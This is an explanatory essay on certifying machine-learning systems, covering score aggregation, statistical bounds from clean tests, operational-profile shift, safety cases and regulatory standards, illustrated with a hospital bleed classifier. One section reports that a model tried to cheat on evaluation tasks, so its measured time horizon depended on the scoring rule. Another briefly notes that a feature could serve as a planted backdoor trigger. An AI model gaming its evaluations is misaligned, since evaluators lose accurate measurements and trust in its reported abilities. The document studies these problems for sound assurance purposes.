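|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 four times, then 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
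| B | 0.85 five times | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.99 four times, then 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The weighted mean shows A's weakness only because the extra weight happens to be on the property where A is weak. If half the weight were on one of A's strong properties instead, A would score 0.89 and beat B.

The product penalises low scores more than the mean does, but it still ranks C above B. It has a clear meaning when a system needs several parts to work, the parts fail independently, and each score is the probability that one part works. Accuracy and calibration aren't probabilities of that kind, and even real components may not fail independently. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites recent experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their reliabilities is invalid. A second agent may then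 add little protection, as with the identical devices in the weapons review's Scenario B.

Suppose the hospital requires every score to be at least 0.8. Since no score can exceed 1, a mean of at least 0.96 or a product of at least 0.8 would guarantee this for five properties. But both rules would reject a classifier that scores 0.95 on all five, since the product of its scores is 0.77. With twelve properties, the mean would have to be at least 0.983. A threshold of 0.8 on the minimum score accepts exactly the classifiers that meet the requirement.

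### When the minimum is enough

The minimum can also combine safety margins in different units. Suppose the hospital has k margins, and each margin m_i guarantees one requirement over its own shift set whenever it is at least t_i. Define

$$M=\min_i\frac{m_i}{t_i}$$

All k guarantees hold exactly when M is at least 1, because M reaches 1 only if every margin reaches its threshold. Dividing each margin by its threshold removes the units, so nobody has to decide how many percentage points of urgent scans equal one unit of image change. M is therefore a single number with a threshold of 1 for every model. The weapons laboratories applied the same rule when they required M/U to exceed 1 for every item on their watch list.

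For example, the hospital's classifier stays within its error limit until 60% of scans are urgent. The hospital expects at most 30%, so the first ratio is 2. If the classifier also tolerates an average image change of 5 units, and the hospital expects at most 4, the second ratio is 1.25. M is then 1.25, and the classifier passes.

However, separate margins don't cover both shifts happening together, as the earlier example of urgent scans and portable machines showed. The hospital therefore also needs a margin for the combination.

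Sampling error is another problem. If each of five margins has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one guarantee is false could be as high as 25%. The hospital would need 99% confidence in each to have 95% confidence in all five.

The most serious limitation is that M covers only the failure modes on the hospital's list. A developer can raise a mean by adding an easy test. For example, one extra score of 1 would raise A's mean from 0.85 to 0.875. Adding an easy test can't raise a minimum, but a developer can still raise it by leaving out a hard test.

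Pan and colleagues recommend drawing up the list by adapting failure mode and effects analysis, a standard engineering method for working out how and why each part of a system could fail and how anyone would notice. They apply it to the model, the connections between parts, and the organisation around the system. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component appears to have failed on its own, so a hospital that listed only component failures would miss this one.

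The method makes it less likely that a shift is missing from the list, but it can't show that the list is complete. Tests of the listed shifts are weak evidence about unlisted ones. Corso and colleagues found that ordinary test accuracy predicted accuracy under one shift better than accuracy under another shift did.

### Checking the model's reasons

In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that the list should include how a model reaches its answers. They use "explanation" to mean a profile of how strongly each input feature affects the output.

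Their main theorem compares two models that are identical except that one gives a large weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. The models have the same accuracy, calibration and coverage in testing, but they give different answers when that feature is nonzero in deployment. An attacker could plant such a feature as a hidden trigger. This resembles the two-worlds argument, except that the models differ instead of the correct answers, so someone can tell the models apart before deployment by comparing their sensitivity to each feature.

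The theorem is sound, but deciding which model is compromised requires a trusted profile to compare with. A tester may not need access to the model's weights, because they could also change one feature at a time and see whether the output changes. This works only if they try the right feature.

Shakhovska and colleagues then tested the two types of certificate on models trained to predict which of 30,066 Telegram messages people would forward most. The prediction certificate was the coverage of conformal prediction sets, with a target of 90%. The explanation certificate was the distance between a model's profile and a reference profile.

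The two certificates failed under different conditions. With 2,400 training messages, coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May as the news changed, while the explanation profile hardly changed. With only 300 training messages, coverage was still 91%, but the profile's distance from the reference was 0.33, compared with 0.13 for 4,000 messages. The same pattern appeared in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate.

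They call the set of conditions in which both certificates hold the "competence envelope". As conditions get worse in any direction, the envelope ends where either certificate first fails, so the minimum rule applies here too. If they had averaged the two certificates, a stable explanation could have compensated for poor coverage.

The second certificate may not measure whether an explanation is trustworthy. The main experiment used a linear model, whose feature contributions add up exactly to its output, so the explanation was accurate even with 300 training messages. The distance was larger because less data produced a different model, not because the explanation was misleading.

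The envelope also isn't known in advance, because measuring coverage in May requires outcomes from May. Its edge depends on the chosen threshold. February's coverage of 89% meets the 88% minimum in Shakhovska and colleagues' map of the envelope, but elsewhere they withhold the prediction certificate from February onwards because 89% is below the 90% target.

### One model, three time horizons

A score that summarises only one ability can also change with the scoring convention. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "50% time horizon". eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes this as how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

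In June 2026, METR (2026) published estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had tried to cheat on some tasks. The estimates depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

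Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, and it considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The choice of figure even affects how the model ranks against others. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure is more than 20 times larger.

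Each treatment of cheating has a reasonable purpose. Counting it as failure measures how well the model does the task as intended, while counting it as success comes closer to measuring what the model can achieve by any means. A buyer who saw only one of the three numbers wouldn't know what it measured.

### Why publish a composite at all?

Economists and governments have long used composite scores, and the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* gives technical guidance on using them to compare and rank countries. *The role of composite indices in international economic diplomacy* (Charles et al., 2022) quotes an earlier OECD document that acknowledges their many deficiencies but predicts that people will keep using them because they present a lot of information in a form that a general audience can understand. A hospital choosing among 20 products has a similar need, and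 an average is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist.

For ranking, an average can be better than a minimum because it doesn't penalise a developer for testing more properties. If five properties all have a true score of 0.90 and each measurement has a standard error of 0.02, the lowest measured score will be about 0.88 on average. With twelve properties, it will be about 0.87.

Readers can also challenge a published formula. In their published paper, Rabanser and colleagues thank four readers for finding a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier version. A committee that discusses twelve metrics and then votes also gives some metrics more weight than others, but outsiders can't see those weights or check them for mistakes.

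## How much evidence must stand behind the number, and what do assurance standards ask for?

A safety margin can be the same number whether it comes from 30 scans or 30,000. The number of scans matters most for rare, serious failures, which an average error rate of 5% can hide. Suppose the hospital is most worried that the classifier will miss large bleeds, and will tolerate missing at most 1% of them. The developer tests the classifier on 3,000 scans with large bleeds, and it flags every one.

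### What a clean record proves

If the classifier misses a share p of large bleeds, it gets n independent test scans right with a probability of (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is 0.1%, a tenth of the hospital's 1% limit. Meeting that limit alone would have taken 299 clean tests.

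A system has to be much better than the claim to pass such a test reliably. A classifier that really missed 0.1% of large bleeds would catch 3,000 in a row only 5% of the time. For a 95% chance of doing so, its miss rate would have to be about 58 times lower. A single miss in 3,000 raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.16%. If the developer then repairs the classifier, the repaired version is a different program, and strictly its testing has to start over.

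The tests must also be independent. Five scans from each of 600 patients would count as fewer than 3,000 tests, because scans of the same patient are not independent, and neither are repeated answers to one problem.

For much rarer failures, testing alone becomes infeasible. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems allowed to fail only about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for one computer and 340 years for a thousand. They found that models that extrapolate from the falling rate at which testers find faults don't solve the problem. Running several separately written programs and taking a vote doesn't help either, because nobody can show by testing at this level of reliability that the programs fail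 independently.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion from Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If an assessor starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, and the system then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). The system therefore has a 50% chance of surviving another t hours, but only a 9% chance of surviving another 10t hours. An assessor who believes the system is far more reliable than that must have believed so before the tests.

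Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse than human drivers, they would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

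The hospital is far from these extremes. It has ten times as many clean tests as its limit requires, so its main concern is whether those tests represent its future patients.

### When the tests and the patients differ

A software system's operational profile is the frequency with which each kind of input occurs in actual use. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) studied what testers can claim when they tested with a different profile.

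Suppose kind i makes up a share t_i of the n clean tests and a share q_i of actual use. In the worst case, all the remaining failures belong to the kind that the tests under-represent most. For large n, the 95% bound is then about

$$\frac{3}{n}\,\max_i\frac{q_i}{t_i}$$

If no kind of large bleed is more than five times as common in deployment as in the test, the hospital's bound rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, which is still within the limit.

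But suppose 2% of the bleeds will appear on a scanner that wasn't in the test. The classifier might miss all of them, so the worst case is 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%. More tests on the familiar scanners could never bring this below 2%, but a dozen clean tests on the new one would bring it back to 0.5%. Those twelve tests show only that the classifier misses at most 22% of bleeds on the new scanner, but because that scanner sees just 2% of all bleeds, those misses are at most 0.44% of the total.

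A developer who doesn't know the future profile can plan for several. Suppose there are four types of scanner, each of which might supply up to 40% of the cases. With 750 clean tests on each type, the bound is 3 × 0.4/750 = 0.16% for every mix within those limits. The developer could get back to 0.1% with 60% more tests, which seems a modest increase for covering so many profiles. If any one type might supply all the cases, the bound with 750 tests per type would be 0.4%.

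In *Safety Performance of Neural Networks in the Presence of Covariate Shift*, Cheng, Ruess and Theodorou (2023) propose adjusting the test set after deployment, when the operator has new inputs but no labels. They record how strongly selected neurons respond to the new inputs and sort the responses into bins. An optimisation program then removes the fewest test cases needed to bring each neuron's share of responses in each bin within a tolerance ε of its share for the new inputs. The developer remeasures performance on the remaining cases.

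If portable machines produced 200 of 1,000 test scans but 40% of scans in use, this method would have to discard 500 of the 800 other scans. Reweighting would lose less, leaving an effective sample size of 800. Neither approach can help with a scanner that has no scans in the test set. Cheng and colleagues tried their method in a small feasibility study on handwritten digits. Their method matches each neuron separately, so two sets of inputs could pass the check and still differ in how neurons respond together.

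### Adding what the assessor already believes

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, for example from earlier versions. An ordinary Bayesian analysis could use that knowledge, but it would require the hospital to assign a probability to every possible miss rate, which few people could do honestly. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) developed conservative Bayesian inference in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. With this method, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the analysis uses the least favourable distribution that agrees with them.

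Suppose an assessor has a prior confidence of θ that the miss rate is at most ε, and wants to claim that it is at most some larger value b. The least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b. After n clean tests, confidence in the claim is therefore at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-b)^n}$$

The table shows how many clean tests it takes to reach 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.1%, starting from different degrees of belief that it is at most 0.01%.

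| Prior confidence that the miss rate is at most 0.01% | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 70% | 2,329 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |

The rule of three needs 2,995 tests for the same bound, so a well-founded prior belief can remove the need for most of the testing. But this reduction depends on the assessor claiming a looser bound than the one they already believe. If the hospital claimed 0.01%, b would equal ε, and no number of clean tests would raise the guaranteed confidence above θ.

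The formula also treats the tests as a sample of actual use. Tests that didn't include a particular scanner provide no evidence about it, so any confidence about that scanner has to come from the prior belief. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) adds that suitable prior knowledge is hard to obtain for machine learning, because models have a vast number of possible inputs and are sensitive to small changes in them.

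### Building the estimate from small regions

One way to get more from each labelled case is to test the classifier on many inputs close to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine such tests with an operational profile. They divide the space of inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each: Op_i, the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i, the chance that the classifier gets an input in that cell wrong. The overall probability of an error is then

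$$\lambda=\sum_i \text{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

The trauma unit's error rate of 9% came from the same calculation with two very large cells. The formula keeps the profile separate from the classifier's weaknesses, so if the mix of patients changes, the assessor can replace the Op_i without retesting every cell.

Zhao and colleagues choose cells small enough that all inputs in one should have the same correct answer. In their main example, the inputs are points in a unit square, and points from different classes are always at least about 0.004 apart, so they use 62,500 cells of that width. They estimate λ_i by sampling points in the cell and counting the wrong answers, and Op_i by smoothing the observed data into a density. They add up the uncertainties, treating all the estimates as independent, to get an upper bound on λ.

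Dong and colleagues, who extended the method, report these results for three artificial datasets.

| Dataset | Test error | Estimated error probability | 97.5% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 1.80% | 0.489% | 0.490% |
| Sparse data | 8.00% | 0.829% | 0.832% |
| Dense data | 0.79% | 0.525% | 0.525% |

In all three cases, the upper bound is lower than the test error, and for the sparse data it is nearly ten times lower. If the test data follow the operational profile, both figures should estimate the same probability. Dong and colleagues take the gap in the main example to mean that the model is robust, but part of it may also come from how the method labels cells. If a cell contains no labelled data, the method treats the classifier's own majority answer there as correct, so a mistake that fills the whole cell counts as a success.

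The rule for empty cells assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. In the bad world of the two-worlds argument, the classifier is wrong about every scan from the new scanner. Those scans make up 40% of deployment, and the method would record almost no errors on them. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is strong where a model has such "failure regions", and suggest paying people to label cases there.

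Photographs have far too many cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (8 or 16 for the standard datasets), estimate the profile from those, and test a random sample of regions. The results can still be useful for comparing models. When they trained a robot's traffic-sign detector on deliberately altered images to make it more robust, its average precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81, and their estimates suggested that gaining robustness while losing precision can make a model less reliable overall.

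### Where the numbers go in a safety case

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. UK regulation requires one for nuclear installations. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts of a safety case as claims, evidence for them, and arguments that connect the two. A test result is evidence for one of several claims.

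For the hospital's large bleeds, the case might rest on these claims.

| Claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier misses at most 0.1% of bleeds in the test profile | 3,000 clean tests | An update to the classifier |
| No tested kind becomes more than five times as common | Admission records | Taking over a trauma unit |
| At most 2% of bleeds appear on untested scanners | Equipment register | Buying new scanners |
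| Radiologists still define a large bleed in the same way | Regular checks of labels | New diagnostic criteria |

Together these claims support a miss rate of at most 2.5%, which is over the limit. The table shows that the third claim is responsible, so the hospital should test the new scanner instead of collecting more scans from the old ones. The clean record alone, with its bound of 0.1%, would have suggested that nothing needed fixing. Each claim could also be false, and as with separate margins, those chances can add up.

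Lee and colleagues argue that this form of argument is hard to apply to AI systems. Traditional safety cases assume a fixed design with known ways of failing, but developers discover many of a large model's abilities only after training it. There is often no certified system or agreed correct answer to compare the model with. An outside supplier may also change the model without the owner's knowledge, which would void the first claim in the table. Lee and colleagues therefore want the owner to keep updating the safety case with results from tests and monitoring.

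A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the type had a recent safety case. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had largely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A classifier's safety case could go wrong in the same way if the people preparing it look only for evidence that supports its claims.

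### What the official documents require

Five documents give a fair picture of what official bodies expect:

- The National Academies report of 2025 on safety-critical machine learning, which is advice and a research agenda.
- *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).
- ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a specification for the car industry.
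- UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products such as driverless vehicles, from the safety company UL.
- Article 15 of the EU AI Act (2024), the only one of the five that is law.

| Document | Is one metric enough? | Numerical target for the model | Declared operating domain | Monitoring in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Academies | No | None | Yes | Yes |
| EASA concept paper | No | None of its own; the aircraft's safety objectives apply | Yes | Yes |
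| ISO/PAS 8800 | No | None; developers derive their own | Yes | Yes |
| UL 4600 | No, it requires a safety case | None | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Requires accuracy metrics but doesn't say how many | None | As an "intended purpose", under other articles | Under other articles |

None of these standards sets a general pass mark for a model. EASA comes closest to the mathematics of the earlier sections, because it asks developers for quantifiable bounds on how well a model generalises. UL 4600 requires companies to track indicators that show whether the claims in the safety case still hold on the road.

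Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand. Manufacturers must therefore have a number, but they can propose which one. These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. The hospital's classifier would probably belong to the second group, as a medical device.

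These documents rely heavily on the operating domain, a description of the conditions under which a system may run, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that without one, nobody can assess the safety of a general-purpose model, because it has too many possible uses and therefore too many risks. A domain resembles a shift set, but it usually states only which conditions may occur. A certificate also needs to account for how often they occur, because the hospital's error rate depends on both.

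The National Academies' approach deals with this by dividing the domain into scenarios and measuring performance in each. If the error rate is within the limit in every scenario, it is within the limit for every mix of them. The report therefore calls for research on models whose risk stays below a tolerance over a range of scenario frequencies. The hospital needs a certificate of this kind. But to show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 1% of large bleeds in each of 50 scenarios, the developer would need 299 tests without a miss in every scenario, or 14,950 in total, instead of 299 overall. The scenarios must also cover everything that can happen, and conditions within each must stay the same.

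A system also has to detect when it has left its domain. The National Academies point out that a detector based on machine learning will make mistakes too. Estimates of how well a system detects novelty assume that the novel cases in the test represent future ones, and Finding 3-7 of the report states that such assumptions "cannot be checked prior to deployment". The hospital can detect a new scanner more easily than a new disease, because image files usually record which machine produced them but have no such label for a new disease.

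*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) shows how monitoring could feed into a safety assessment while a system runs. In a simulated convoy of self-driving vehicles, a monitor compares each camera image with the training data in three colour channels. It flags the traffic-sign reader as unreliable if the difference in any channel has a p-value of 0.01 or less. A probabilistic model combines this warning with speed, distance and sensor quality to choose one of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". In the last state, the vehicles switch to a simpler form of cruise control. Three tests at the 1% level could raise false alarms on up to 3% of ordinary images, which may be acceptable when a false alarm only slows the convoy down.

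### The dispute over numerical targets

Dong and colleagues favour explicit numerical targets. They start from the harm the whole system may cause and work back to each component using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into an accident. Existing legal and regulatory principles can help set the overall target. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, UK law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, and the FDA requires many new devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. For many AI systems, Dong and colleagues think the average performance of people doing the same job is a promising benchmark.

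The hospital could have derived its 1% limit by assuming that large bleeds occur in 1% of scans and that a tenth of the missed ones reach a radiologist too late. If it accepts one such delay per 100,000 scans, the classifier may miss at most 0.00001/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1% of large bleeds. Writing the derivation down lets critics challenge specific assumptions. For example, if radiologists come to rely on the flags and leave unflagged scans until later, perhaps half of the missed bleeds will reach them too late. The limit then falls to 0.2%, which the bound of 0.5% no longer meets.

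Khlaaf is sceptical of applying hardware-style reliability figures to software. A metal part may break at random, but software fails systematically, because the same input in the same conditions triggers the same design fault. She argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and doesn't help people find the underlying faults. Her example risk assessment does include likelihoods, but as broad bands, one of which runs from one in a thousand to one in ten.

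The point about finding faults is strong, since a developer can't learn from a miss rate of 0.1% which bleeds the classifier misses or why. But systematic faults can still produce a meaningful failure rate. In Zhao and colleagues' definition, the classifier's answer to each input is fixed, and the randomness comes entirely from which inputs arrive. The rate therefore depends on both the classifier and its operational profile, and a hospital that quotes it without the profile is treating it as a property of the software alone.

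Numbers can also make weak evidence look strong. In the main example in Dong and colleagues' table, the bound is only 0.001 percentage points above the estimate, but the measured test error is more than three times as large. The narrow interval covers only sampling error, not the much larger doubt about whether the labels in empty cells are right. Leaving out the number wouldn't remove that doubt, and experts who judge nuclear weapons have had to rely on unquantified judgement for similar reasons. A target is most useful where the hospital can count the relevant events, such as missed bleeds on scanners it already uses. For a new scanner that nobody has tested, a figure with three significant digits would be misleading.
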